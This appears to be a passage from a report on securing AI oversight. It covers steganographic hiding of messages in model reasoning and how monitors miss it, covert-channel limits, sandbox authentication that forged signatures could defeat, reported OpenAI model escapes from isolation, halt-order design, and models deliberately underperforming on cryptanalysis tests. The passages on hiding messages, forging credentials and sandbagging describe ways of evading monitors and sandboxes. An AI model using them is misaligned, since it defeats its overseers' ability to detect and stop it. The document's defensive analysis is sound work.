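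Nobody has a reliable description of what a model's reasoning looks like when it contains no hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting examples of innocent reasoning already requires a way to tell which reasoning is innocent. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3 has produced strangely worded reasoning that might be an attempt at a code or a harmless side effect of training. A monitor that flags odd text can therefore raise false alarms and miss messages hidden in normal-looking text.

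### Hiding from a warden with limited computing power

A one-time pad needs a key as long as everything it hides. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that a short key is enough if the warden, who inspects the messages, has limited computing power. Their definition of security assumes that the warden knows the hiding method and the distribution of ordinary messages, and chooses the message to hide, but lacks the key. A scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell its output from ordinary messages noticeably better than by guessing.

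"Provably Secure Steganography" (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that secure schemes for hiding messages exist if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample ordinary messages that fit the conversation so far. The sender can use one-way functions to encrypt a hidden message so that it looks random to anyone without the key, then use the encrypted data to make some of the many arbitrary choices that ordinary writing involves.

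Hopper and colleagues call the sampling the weakest point of their constructions, since a person can't produce truly independent samples of what they might have written. A language model comes closer, because it is trained largely to predict which text is likely. In most deployed systems, though, the developer's software randomly chooses each token, so the model doesn't fully control which sample it sends. The proofs assume perfect sampling, so they do not show that any particular model can hide messages securely.

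Hopper and colleagues also claimed the converse, that secure steganography requires one-way functions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, showed that this isn't true in general, because a sender with unlimited computing time can hide messages securely even if one-way functions don't exist. They also constructed an artificial kind of traffic, based on digital signatures, in which efficient hiding at a high rate is possible only if one-way functions do *not* exist. Neither result changes the part that matters to overseers, which is that if one-way functions exist, an efficient sender can hide at least a few bits per message in any traffic with enough variety.

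### The reversed assumption

The other mechanisms assume that the monitored model cannot break cryptography, but detecting hidden messages assumes that it cannot *use* cryptography well. This assumption is a much weaker safeguard, because strong ciphers have been public for decades and using one requires no new discovery.

Detecting hidden messages also reverses the roles of attacker and defender, because the overseer now has to break the cipher. A hidden message is safe if the overseer's best attack needs more computation than the overseer can perform, so a strong cipher helps the model.

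No developer can promise a monitor that catches every hidden message in free text. If an efficient monitor could do that against every possible sender, one-way functions would not exist, and ordinary cryptography depends on them. Monitors can still catch clumsy attempts, which may be the only kind current models can make.

How the three scenarios affect hiding depends on what the sender and receiver share.

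| Shared beforehand | What the hiding relies on | Fails first in |
|---|---|---|
| No secret | A public-key scheme | Scenario A with RSA or elliptic curves, B with structured lattices |
| A short key | A cipher or similar keyed function | Scenario C |
| A random key as long as the message | No hardness assumption | None of the three |

*Public-Key Steganography* notes that information-theoretic security is impossible when the sender and receiver share no secret, so hiding a message then has to rely on a computational assumption. An overseer can't safely assume that two copies of a model share no secret, since they have the same weights and training.

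In scenario C, hiding messages with a short key becomes less secure. This is the scenario's only benefit to an overseer, and it depends on the overseer also knowing the attack. If the model found the weakness and kept it secret, the overseer would be no better at detecting hidden messages, and the model could forge the overseer's logs and receipts.

Even then, agents that share a long key can still hide messages. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes a steganographic version of the one-time pad and extends it to longer messages by stretching a short key with a pseudorandom generator. Scenario C rules out the stretching but not the basic method. However, hiding a megabyte takes about a megabyte of random key, which both sides must obtain and store out of the overseer's sight. An overseer who controls the agents' storage can delete random-looking data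 that has no known purpose.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that compares how much a text helps the model that wrote it and how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability. If the text helps the first model much more, it probably contains something that only that model can read. The test doesn't require a description of ordinary text.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips using reasoning that other models would find hard to follow. Reading this reasoning raised the trained model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model without the special training gained only about 4 points from the same text, so about 92% of the benefit was available only to the trained model. When both readers were the same model, the difference between their gains was close to zero, as it should be.

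The result depends on the trusted reader. A weak reader starts from a lower level, so it can gain more from the text than the author does, which can mask hidden content. In another experiment, letting the trusted reader think for longer narrowed the gap between its gain and the author's, because it worked out more of the private meaning. The result also depends on the question. In one test, the same text showed almost no gap when the readers had to solve the original problem, but a large one when they had to say whether the author had mentioned being under evaluation. An overseer therefore has to decide in advance which secrets to test for.

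The method also requires that the overseer can show the text to both readers and safely observe what they do with it. Any hidden content must have an effect during the test, so the method would miss a message that becomes useful only a month later. The monitored model must also use the hidden content in the test as it would elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical checks that take little compute and using their own comparison for cases that need closer examination.

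### Limiting what a message can carry

No monitor can recognise every hidden message, so the overseer needs a protection that doesn't depend on recognising them. Computer security has a precedent. Hopper and colleagues cite a US Defense Department guide to *covert channels*, which programs can use to exchange information against a system's rules. Where removing a channel is impractical, the guide recommends limiting how much information it can carry and auditing its use.

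Suppose one model reviews code written by another and must reply with one of 16 fixed options, such as "approve", "reject: fails tests" or "reject: needs human review". Trusted software sends the overseer's wording for the chosen option. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so each reply carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, including its visible meaning. This limit depends only on the number of options, so it holds in all three scenarios and for any key length.

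The overseer has to count everything the receiver can observe. If the model can give any of 16 answers or decline to answer, it has 17 options, which can carry about 4.1 bits. A choice of eight sending times adds 3 bits, so the trusted software should send every reply on a fixed schedule.

A free-text reply can carry far more hidden information than a reply chosen from 16 options. If the wording of a 500-token reply leaves an average of one bit of choice per token, the reply could carry up to 500 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A choice among 16 options carries at most four bits, so sending the key that way would take at least 64 replies. Sending a terabyte of weights that way would take two trillion replies, or about 63,000 years at one per second.

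At 4 bits each, a thousand replies can carry 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, enough for a short paragraph. The overseer should therefore set a budget for hidden bits over the whole period in which a secret is worth stealing, and change keys before the model could have used up that budget.

To avoid detection, a sender must hide even fewer bits. Hopper and colleagues prove that, for the general kind of scheme they study, the number of hidden bits cannot exceed the traffic's *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely message. If an honest reviewer would approve 90% of submissions, independently of one another, the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits per reply. A hundred replies could then securely hide at most about 15 bits instead of 400. A reviewer that sent more would have to reject code unusually often, and the overseer could detect this by counting rejections.

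Limits on how much hidden information a model can send work best against the theft of long secrets and against detailed planning. They do much less against a single prearranged signal, because even one bit can be harmful if two agents have already agreed that a certain reply means "start now". The overseer therefore also has to restrict what the receiving agent can do.

Many messages need more detail than a fixed list allows, but a form can provide it. Suppose an agent reports an expense by choosing one of 1,000 amounts, one of eight categories and one of 31 dates. The report can carry at most about 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 bits. If trusted software reads the amount from the invoice instead, the limit falls to about 8 bits.

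Forms should not let the model supply random-looking data. A 32-byte random number field lets the model choose 256 bits freely, and nobody can distinguish good random data from a well-encrypted message. Trusted software should generate nonces and keys, as the overseer's checker does for the signed test report.

Limiting the model to a fixed set of verdicts loses its explanations, which are often the most useful part of a review. The overseer can keep them by sending the full text to a human reader and only the verdict to the other agents. People then have to avoid pasting the explanation into another agent's instructions.

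### Rewriting by a trusted system

Where agents need to exchange free text, a trusted system can rewrite each message before delivering it. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who replaces every message with a new, independently chosen one destroys all hidden content. This also destroys the visible content, so a useful rewriter has to preserve some of the original message.

Their analysis gives a limit on how much hidden content can survive. Let δ be the largest share of ordinary messages that the warden could replace with a single message. If δ = 1, the warden can make every message identical and nothing gets through. For smaller values, a well-designed scheme can get close to log₂(1/δ) bits per message past the warden, but no general scheme can reliably exceed that. If the rewriter must preserve only a report's verdict, and there are 16 equally common verdicts, then δ = 1/16 and up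 to 4 bits survive, the same as with 16 fixed options. If the rewriter must preserve every fact and the order of the argument, δ is tiny and much more can survive. Light paraphrasing therefore offers no guarantee, and Anwar and colleagues cite hiding schemes that withstand it.

The model that rewrites the output should be different from the monitored model, because a copy might understand a hidden message and pass it on. The rewriter must also ignore any instructions in the text it rewrites.

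Rewriting takes time and computation. For a 500-token message, the rewriter must generate roughly another 500 tokens. At 50 tokens per second that takes ten seconds, so a task that passes through ten agents in turn would take more than a minute and a half longer. A smaller rewriter is faster but more likely to make mistakes.

The rewriter's mistakes are often the larger drawback. If it changes the meaning of 1% of messages and a task involves 50 messages, there is a 39% chance that at least one will be wrong. Ordinary software should copy names and figures from trusted records so that the rewriter can't alter them. Code needs different treatment because small changes can break it. Trusted software can remove comments, apply a standard layout and run the tests again, but the author could still hide a message in the many choices that the program's logic allows.

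Rewriting also invalidates any signature on a message, so signed tool outputs should bypass the rewriter. The system should log every original message, since rewriting destroys evidence that an investigator may need. The rewriter can add its own watermark to replace any it removes.

Chains of thought are the hardest case, because the model needs its reasoning to finish the task. Rewriting can close the gap between how useful the text is to the model and to a trusted reader, either by making it clearer to the trusted reader or by making it useless to the model. Anwar and colleagues trained a small rewriter on the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it if the model's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the reasoning clear to the trusted reader. A rewriter trained without the reward for a small gap did not nearly eliminate it. The task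 was very simple, and the training required a way to measure the gap.

To test for hidden reasoning after training, Anthropic collects a model's reasoning, has another model paraphrase it, and trains one copy of the original base model on each version. If the copy trained on the original text performs better, the paraphrasing may have removed useful hidden content. According to Anwar and colleagues, no other leading developer has publicly reported tests that try to rule out encoded reasoning. They also explain why both outcomes are hard to interpret. If there is a difference, the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step rather than hidden content. If there is no difference, hidden content may have survived paraphrasing, or the copy trained on the original text may have seen too few examples to learn to use it.

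## Authentication at the edge of a sandbox

Limiting what a model's messages can carry achieves little if the model can send them through other channels. The model's sandbox should block those channels. Its boundary combines two kinds of barrier.

*Isolation* removes the model's path to other systems. The model may run on separate hardware, on a machine with no network link, or inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor keeps apart from everything else on the same hardware. None of these barriers uses cryptography, so scenarios A, B and C don't affect them directly. They can still fail if the hypervisor has a bug or someone connects a machine to the wrong network.

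Authentication leaves a connection open and checks who is using it. Certificates, access tokens, signed software and signed stop orders all work this way, and all rely on the model being unable to forge a signature or tag. Most sandboxes need some authentication because an agent with no connections can't fetch software or deliver its work.

### One request, check by check

Suppose a coding agent in a sandbox needs a software library from a package service elsewhere on the company's network. Companies arrange the checks differently, but a typical request goes like this.

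1. Before the agent starts, the host machine loads the sandbox's *image*, a file containing its operating system and programs, and verifies the publisher's signature on it. The signature often uses the P-256 elliptic curve and SHA-256.
2. The agent sends its request. The hypervisor and a firewall let the request reach one machine, the gateway, and block every other address.
3. The sandbox and the gateway open a TLS connection and show each other certificates, usually signed with RSA or P-256. They agree on a key using an elliptic curve, sometimes combined with ML-KEM, and encrypt the rest with AES.
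4. The agent attaches an *access token*, a short note that identifies the agent, lists what it may do and gives an expiry time. An identity service outside the sandbox has signed the token, typically with RSA or P-256. Some systems use HMAC-SHA256 instead.
5. The package service verifies the token and looks up whether this agent may download this library.
6. The service returns the library, and the installer verifies the developer's signature, commonly made with RSA, P-256 or Ed25519.

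| Barrier | What it depends on | Fails first in |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall and hypervisor | Correct software and settings | None of the three |
| Signed image | P-256 and SHA-256 | Scenario A |
| Certificates | RSA or P-256 | Scenario A |
| Secrecy of the connection | Elliptic curve, with or without ML-KEM, then AES | Scenario A, or B with ML-KEM |
| Access token | RSA or P-256, or HMAC-SHA256 | Scenario A, or C with HMAC |
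| Permission lookup | Correct software and settings | None of the three |
| Signed library | RSA, P-256 or Ed25519 | Scenario A |

The access token is the most serious weak point in scenario A. Every service that checks tokens needs the identity service's public key, so operators don't keep that key secret. A model that could compute the private key from the public key could issue itself a token in anyone's name, including an administrator's, with any permissions and any expiry time. The lookup in step 5 would then work correctly on a false identity. Adding ML-KEM to the connection wouldn't help, because ML-KEM keeps a conversation secret without proving who is taking part.

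Research clusters also hold things more sensitive than software libraries. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes protecting unreleased model weights as paramount.

### A signed module between an AI and a car

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete safety proposal on checks of this kind. The proposal puts a *rule enforcement module* between an AI system and the critical equipment it controls. The paper describes the cryptography that protects the module as infeasible to break "even for future AI", provided that well-established cryptographic assumptions hold.

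The main example is a self-driving car. A controller runs the module and is wired to the steering, brakes and sensors. The AI runs on a separate device and can only send commands to the module. The module compares each command with rules written by human experts and, if necessary, replaces it with a safe one. If the AI commands a sharper turn than the rules allow at the current speed, the module turns the wheel only to the permitted angle.

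Signatures protect both the module and its rules. The responsible official signs each new set of rules on an offline terminal, which can stay switched off between uses. The private key never leaves a chip in a USB key the official carries. When the controller starts, a security chip called a TPM begins a chain of checks. The system verifies each program's signature before loading it, and the module is last in the chain. The module then verifies the rules with a built-in public key. Wang and colleagues give Ed25519, RSA-3072 and ECDSA as examples of suitable algorithms.

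In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small grid maps. Alone, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps and 10% of the time on 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted it for new ones, it always succeeded. In other tests, the controller refused to load a module or a rules file that the researchers had altered. These tests show that the system rejects invalid signatures, but none used a forged signature that was valid.

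### What the claim assumes

Wang and colleagues imagine an AI attacker with the worst possible intentions and "infinite intelligence", including complete knowledge of the system's design and source code. But they also assume that the AI and the critical equipment are on physically separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write rules good enough to prevent disaster.

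Their cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic-curve problems. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every key. They calculate that finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor.

That figure applies to a cipher such as AES with a 256-bit key. An Ed25519 key is about as long, but the best public attack needs only around 2¹²⁸ operations. At one operation per clock cycle, the same processors could finish in about 3.5 billion years, which is still far too long to be useful to an attacker. But mathematics that people have discovered makes this attack about 10³⁸ times faster than trying every key.

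An infinitely intelligent AI would presumably know any methods people have missed, so the design is secure against it only if the underlying problems really are hard.

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that every command reaching the equipment is acceptable. It uses three statements about cryptography:

- Each public key has exactly one matching private key.
- Verifying a signature reverses the signing operation and recovers the original data.
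- Two different inputs never have the same hash.

The statement about verification describes the small RSA example, in which cubing the signature 16 gave back the message 4, but not Ed25519 or ECDSA, where verification returns only yes or no. The statement about hashes can't be literally true, because there are far more possible inputs than 256-bit fingerprints. Wang and colleagues dismiss collisions as too improbable to happen, which is reasonable for accidental collisions, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

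These faults can be fixed, but the proof has a more important gap. In scenario A, all three statements can be true while the conclusion is false. The public key still has one private key, verification still reverses signing, and the hash function still resists collisions, but the AI can compute the private key and sign its own rules.

The proof misses this case because its equations cover only signatures that the official terminals made on the genuine module and rules. The proof also needs the premise that nobody else can make a valid signature. In their informal analysis, Wang and colleagues treat this property, called unforgeability, as established for the algorithms they name.

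### The car in the three scenarios

In scenario A, every signature algorithm that Wang and colleagues name fails. The chip in the USB key prevents theft of the private key, but a model that can compute that key doesn't need to steal it. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring several officials to sign important rules, but this doesn't help if they all use the same broken scheme.

Two other design choices make the loss worse. The signed rules can travel over an unsecured channel, since the module would detect any tampering. The module also treats a rule update as one kind of incoming command, so a valid signature is mainly what distinguishes an official's update from a message sent by the AI. If the AI can forge signatures, there is no guarantee that people wrote the rules in force.

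As with signed tool outputs, ML-DSA would restore the protection in scenario A and SLH-DSA in scenarios A and B, but no standard signature scheme would help in scenario C. SLH-DSA's large signatures matter little for a rules file that changes a few times a year. The start-up checks may be harder to upgrade if the car's security chip or firmware supports only older schemes.

Physical separation doesn't depend on cryptography. The AI has no wire to the brakes, and the module limits the steering angle by simple arithmetic. The offline terminals also remain useful, because network attacks can't reach them while officials review and sign the rules. Only the transfer of the signed rules from the terminal to the car loses its protection.

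A manufacturer could restore that step without cryptography by making the stored rules read-only unless a technician turns a physical switch. The technician would bring the new rules on a disk. This is practical for a power station but expensive for cars, because updating a million cars at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours of work.

### Cheaper ways in

The controller in *Governable AI* runs Linux, and the start-up checks establish only that it is the approved copy. That copy can contain bugs, which an attacker could exploit after start-up without changing the stored copy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the operating system safe from compromise because of these checks.

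In any sandbox, a monitored model has little reason to attempt cryptanalysis if a software flaw or a wrong setting will let it through with much less effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in.

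The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The attack on HAWK cost roughly $100,000 and broke a scheme that nobody used. A misconfiguration in the test network makes the $168 figure less certain, but only a very large correction would reverse the comparison. An overseer with limited time should therefore fix bugs and settings first.

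Cryptanalysis still matters in sandbox design because breaking a signature scheme compromises every product that uses it at once. Most software flaws affect only one product, so an overseer can layer barriers built from different products and expect them not to all fail together.

Suppose a sandbox has three independent barriers, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the model can use. The model then has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of getting through all three. Now suppose that each barrier also opens for anyone with a valid signature, that all three use the same signature scheme, and that there is a 1% chance that the model can forge these signatures. The chance that the model gets through all three rises to about 1.1%.

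A broken cryptographic scheme also takes longer to fix than a software bug, because every program, certificate and chip that accepts the scheme has to change, rather than one faulty piece of code. Until they do, a forged token may produce the same log entries as a genuine one, whereas a software exploit often causes crashes or other odd behaviour that a monitor can detect.

### How OpenAI contains its models

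OpenAI rebuilt its research environment in 2026 after its models escaped from isolation. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the escape happened in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They used an internal package service, like the one in the request example, to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated.

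OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required stronger sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to open a path to the internet.

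日本時事新聞 reports a smaller escape on 20 September, in which an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured name-lookup service. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

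OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October, describes the problems found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Isolation that depends on software needs repeated testing, even though it contains no cryptography to break.

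OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes the resulting system, in which frontier training now runs with no live internet connection. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer beneath it, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically.

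These barriers mostly work by isolation, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not open them directly, though it might do so indirectly. Administrators can usually change network and cloud settings remotely after logging in, and their logins generally depend on certificates and tokens. Someone who could forge an administrator's credentials might therefore be able to restore a connection that was blocked only by a setting, but not one that lacked a cable.

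Authentication becomes much more important once OpenAI's employees start using a model in their daily work, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, automated safeguards and monitoring than on isolation. Cryptographic checks probably protect many of the systems the model can reach, so an undisclosed weakness in a signature scheme could do the most damage at this stage.

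### Proving that a halt order is authentic

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

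The delay comes from stored permissions, which the software can reuse for a short time without requesting them again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one agent could write 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and that many could write 17.5 million tokens in the same time.

A halt order needs proof that it came from the overseer. The overseer could sign it, add a MAC, or send it over a line that nobody else can use. If the proof is an elliptic-curve signature, a model could forge orders in scenario A. A forged order to stop wastes computing time but is usually safe. A forged permission to continue is much more dangerous, and so is blocking a genuine order to stop.

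Under Control Room's design, a model would gain little by blocking orders. If the system fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until the system is working again. A model that cut the connection would therefore stop itself. The message that most needs protection is the reply that a job may continue.

Like the receipt for a signed test report, that reply should include a fresh nonce. It should also carry a MAC or travel over a physically separate line that the model's machines can't write to. One-time authentication codes would protect the reply even in scenario C.

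Stopping a job is usually safer than continuing it, so any one of several people might be allowed to stop it, while restarting it requires two. False stops can still cause harm. If one shuts down the monitoring system, the model could keep running unobserved, so the software should also block the model's output whenever the monitor stops responding. Frequent false stops could also teach staff to restart jobs without investigating.

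A power switch in the machine room works without a message. Anyone who can enter the room can use it, so its security depends on the lock on the door and on having no second copy of the model running elsewhere.

### Removing links and issuing credentials from outside

The best way to protect the library request is to make it unnecessary. An overseer can put a read-only copy of the approved libraries in each sandbox before the agent starts, then remove the connection to the package service. The agent no longer needs a token, so it has no token check to defeat.

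Replacing a shared service with separate read-only copies of its contents also stops sandboxes from exchanging messages through it. If 1,000 sandboxes can all write to one service, any of 499,500 pairs might communicate this way. With copies, though, an agent can't get a library that nobody thought to include, and a task that requires live web search has to use stored pages.

For the most capable models, the overseer should physically remove network links where possible. A firewall rule is easier to change, but an administrator, or anyone who can forge an administrator's credentials, can reverse it remotely. If the boundary has to remain adjustable, changes could require someone to be present at the machine.

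Some links have to stay, and for those the overseer can keep the credentials out of the sandbox. The agent sends a request without credentials to the gateway, which checks that the request is allowed, obtains a token from the identity service and attaches it before passing the request on. The agent never sees the token, so it can't copy it, hide it in its output or leave it for another agent.

Tokens should also expire quickly. A stolen token that lasts 90 days is useful for up to 25,920 times as long as one that lasts five minutes. But a short lifetime limits only the damage from theft, not from forgery, since a forger can choose any expiry time.

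Random tokens solve this problem. The identity service generates a 128-bit random number, records it in a list with its permissions and expiry time, and sends it to the gateway. The package service checks with the identity service that the number is on the list. A random number has no mathematical structure to exploit, so a forger can only guess. If a million tokens are valid at once and the model makes a trillion guesses, its chance of finding one is about one in 3 × 10²⁰.

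Random tokens remain secure in scenario C as long as the numbers come from a physical source of randomness and the model can't read or alter traffic between the gateway, the package service and the identity service. Signed tokens became popular partly because a service can check them without contacting another system. Random tokens must be looked up in a list of valid tokens for every request, and all requests fail if the list is unavailable. An overseer can accept that more easily than a public website can, because a sandbox should have few connections left and a failed lookup only makes the agent wait.

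## Testing what a model can do against cryptography

Lookups, cables and read-only copies make an overseer less dependent on cryptography, but most systems will keep their signatures and tags for years. Anyone relying on these needs to find out whether the monitored model can break them, preferably before it does. Published research gives only L, the security level implied by the best public attack. The most direct way to learn about M, the level implied by the best attack available to the model, is to test the model.

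### Problems with a known cost

In the simplest test, the model gets a small version of a real scheme and a fixed amount of computing. Cryptographers know how much computing the best public attack needs at each size, so if the model solves a problem with less, it has a better attack.

Elliptic curves suit this kind of test because the best general attack on an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations. Suppose a tester allows a model 2⁵⁰ operations and asks it to find keys on curves of 80, 100, 120 and 140 bits, which take 2⁴⁰, 2⁵⁰, 2⁶⁰ and 2⁷⁰ operations to break by public methods. A model using those methods should get no further than the 100-bit curve. If it finds the key on the 140-bit curve, its attack is at least 2²⁰ times faster than any published one. The tester can quickly check any key the model finds.

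Public challenges work the same way. RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers to factor in 1991. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number from the list, using about 2,700 years of processor time, and anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. HAWK-256 was also a challenge version, never meant for production, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on it was 26 bits better than the best public one.

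An attack's gain at a small size may not carry over to full size. The same attack reduced HAWK-512's security by at least 20 bits, and possibly by 47. An attack that only helps at large sizes won't show up on small challenges. Small random curves also lack the special form of deployed curves such as Curve25519 and BN254, so testing on them can't reveal an attack that exploits that form. Once someone publishes the solution to a challenge, later models may have trained on it, which is why HAWK-256 no longer tests whether a model can discover an attack.

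### Ciphers with rounds removed

AES has no convenient small versions, so testers weaken it by removing rounds. The best attacks on AES-128 reach 7 of its 10 rounds. If a model reached 8, overseers would have a warning while the full cipher still had two more rounds than the model could attack.

The number of rounds is a crude measure, however. Mythos reduced the complexity of the seven-round attack by 8 to 10 bits without reaching an eighth round, so a test that counted only rounds would have shown no progress. No one knows how much harder each remaining round is for an attacker with a new idea, either.

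The tester's choice of target also matters. Attacks near the public record usually take too much computation to run, so experts have to check them on paper. If the target is far below the record, attacks finish quickly, but a success may only repeat known work. The best targets are those where the public attack takes too much computation to run but a much better one would be practical. The 13-round version of LEA turned out to be such a target, since Mythos's attack on it runs on a desktop computer.

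### Open-ended research

In an open-ended test, such as the HAWK and AES projects, researchers name a scheme and ask the model for any improvement on known results. These tests can find weaknesses that nobody thought to set a challenge about, and they most closely resemble how a model would attack cryptography on its own.

These tests are also expensive. At $100,000 per scheme, which is what the work on HAWK and AES cost, testing one model against AES, SHA-256, P-256, Ed25519, ML-KEM and ML-DSA would cost $600,000, and the tester would have to repeat the work for each new model. A leading developer could easily afford that, but many outside auditors could not. Expert time may be scarcer than money, because experts have to judge whether each claimed attack is correct and new. The tests also have no pass mark, and two projects that both fail may have made very different amounts of progress.

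### Why a model might score below its ability

Models can fail because they lack confidence. Mythos, for example, at first declined to attack AES. After it agreed, a researcher still had to tell it not to change its targets, according to messages Anthropic published. A test with a fixed script has no researcher to intervene in this way.

Whether a test finds an attack also depends on luck. One copy of Mythos dismissed the idea that broke HAWK, while another pursued it. If each copy has a 20% chance of pursuing the right idea, a test with one copy will miss the attack 80% of the time. With ten copies working independently, the figure falls to 11%. A test with a few copies may therefore miss attacks that the model could find when it later runs as thousands of agents.

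Safeguards can also hide a model's ability from outside testers. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic began blocking research aimed at new ways to break widely used cryptography (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). An outside tester who counts a blocked request as a failed attempt will underestimate the model. Anthropic could still run the test with the safeguards off, and so could anyone who stole the weights.

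A model might also fail deliberately. If it knows an attack and would benefit from keeping it secret, its best strategy is to report that the scheme looks sound. Testers can compare it with earlier models and be suspicious if it fails where a weaker one succeeded. They can also read its reasoning, but that helps only if the reasoning is honest and has no hidden content. Neither check works against a model that hides a single discovery and performs normally on everything else.

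One verified success can therefore prove that M is below L, but no number of failures can rule that out.

### What a failed search is worth

A failed search is still some evidence that the model can't break a scheme, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find an attack if one existed. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a weakness within the model's reach. If the search would find such a weakness half the time, a failure lowers the chance to 5.3%. If it would find one 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 1.1%, and if it would find one 10% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 9.1%. If the model hides what it finds, the chance stays at 10% however long the search lasts.

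According to Anthropic, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Mythos attacked it. Anyone who had assumed that this review had a 90% chance of finding a weakness, if one existed, would have been badly overconfident. AES has a much longer record, and far more people have tried to break it.

For an overseer, the most relevant failed search for an attack is one by the monitored model itself, provided that the model tried honestly and had more computing power in the test than it can get in use. The overseer needs to know only that this model doesn't have an attack, not that none exists. A new test is needed for a more capable successor, or for the same model with a hundred times the computing power.

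### Margins and jumps

Because tests can miss an attack, overseers also need a safety margin. If a scheme has 128 bits of security and an attacker can perform 2⁸⁰ operations, the margin is 128 − 80 = 48 bits. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take about two weeks to perform 2⁸⁰. If the attacker makes a discovery worth 26 bits, as happened with HAWK-256, the scheme drops to 102 bits and the margin to 22, so the attacker would still need about four million times as much computing. A second discovery of the same size would reduce the scheme to 76 bits, 4 bits below what the attacker can break.

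Faster hardware reduces security margins slowly. Under the 1996 rule of two thirds of a bit per year, a 48-bit margin would last 72 years. A discovery that removes 26 bits takes away 39 of those years at once, and Mythos made one in about 60 hours.

Cryptanalysis advances in jumps because an attack often depends on a single idea, such as using the symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Until someone has that idea, years of work may barely change the computation the best attack needs. The size of the jump depends on how much exploitable structure the scheme contains, which nobody knows beforehand.

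| Size of discovery | Where a jump of this size occurred | What it would leave of a 48-bit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 bits | AES-128 with 7 rounds | 38 to 40 bits |
| 26 bits | HAWK-256 | 22 bits |
| About 40 bits | LEA with 13 rounds | About 8 bits |
| More than 80 bits | SIKE | Nothing; more than 32 bits short |

These jumps occurred in different schemes, so they don't establish the odds for any particular scheme. But they show why an overseer can't assume that the next jump will be no larger than the largest so far. For example, someone who had watched only AES might have considered a 20-bit reserve generous.

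CIRG recommends that users of the current post-quantum standards choose the highest security level each application can support. Against the same attacker, a 256-bit scheme has a margin of 176 bits, enough to absorb six discoveries like the one on HAWK-256. But a larger key doesn't help if the work an attack requires grows only slowly with key size. An attack broke SIKE's largest version, designed to be as hard to break as AES-256, in under a day.

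### The pause

Testing models' cryptographic abilities has become politically contentious. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they do this testing before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They had reported the undisclosed weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that US officials and AI companies had been in private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work.

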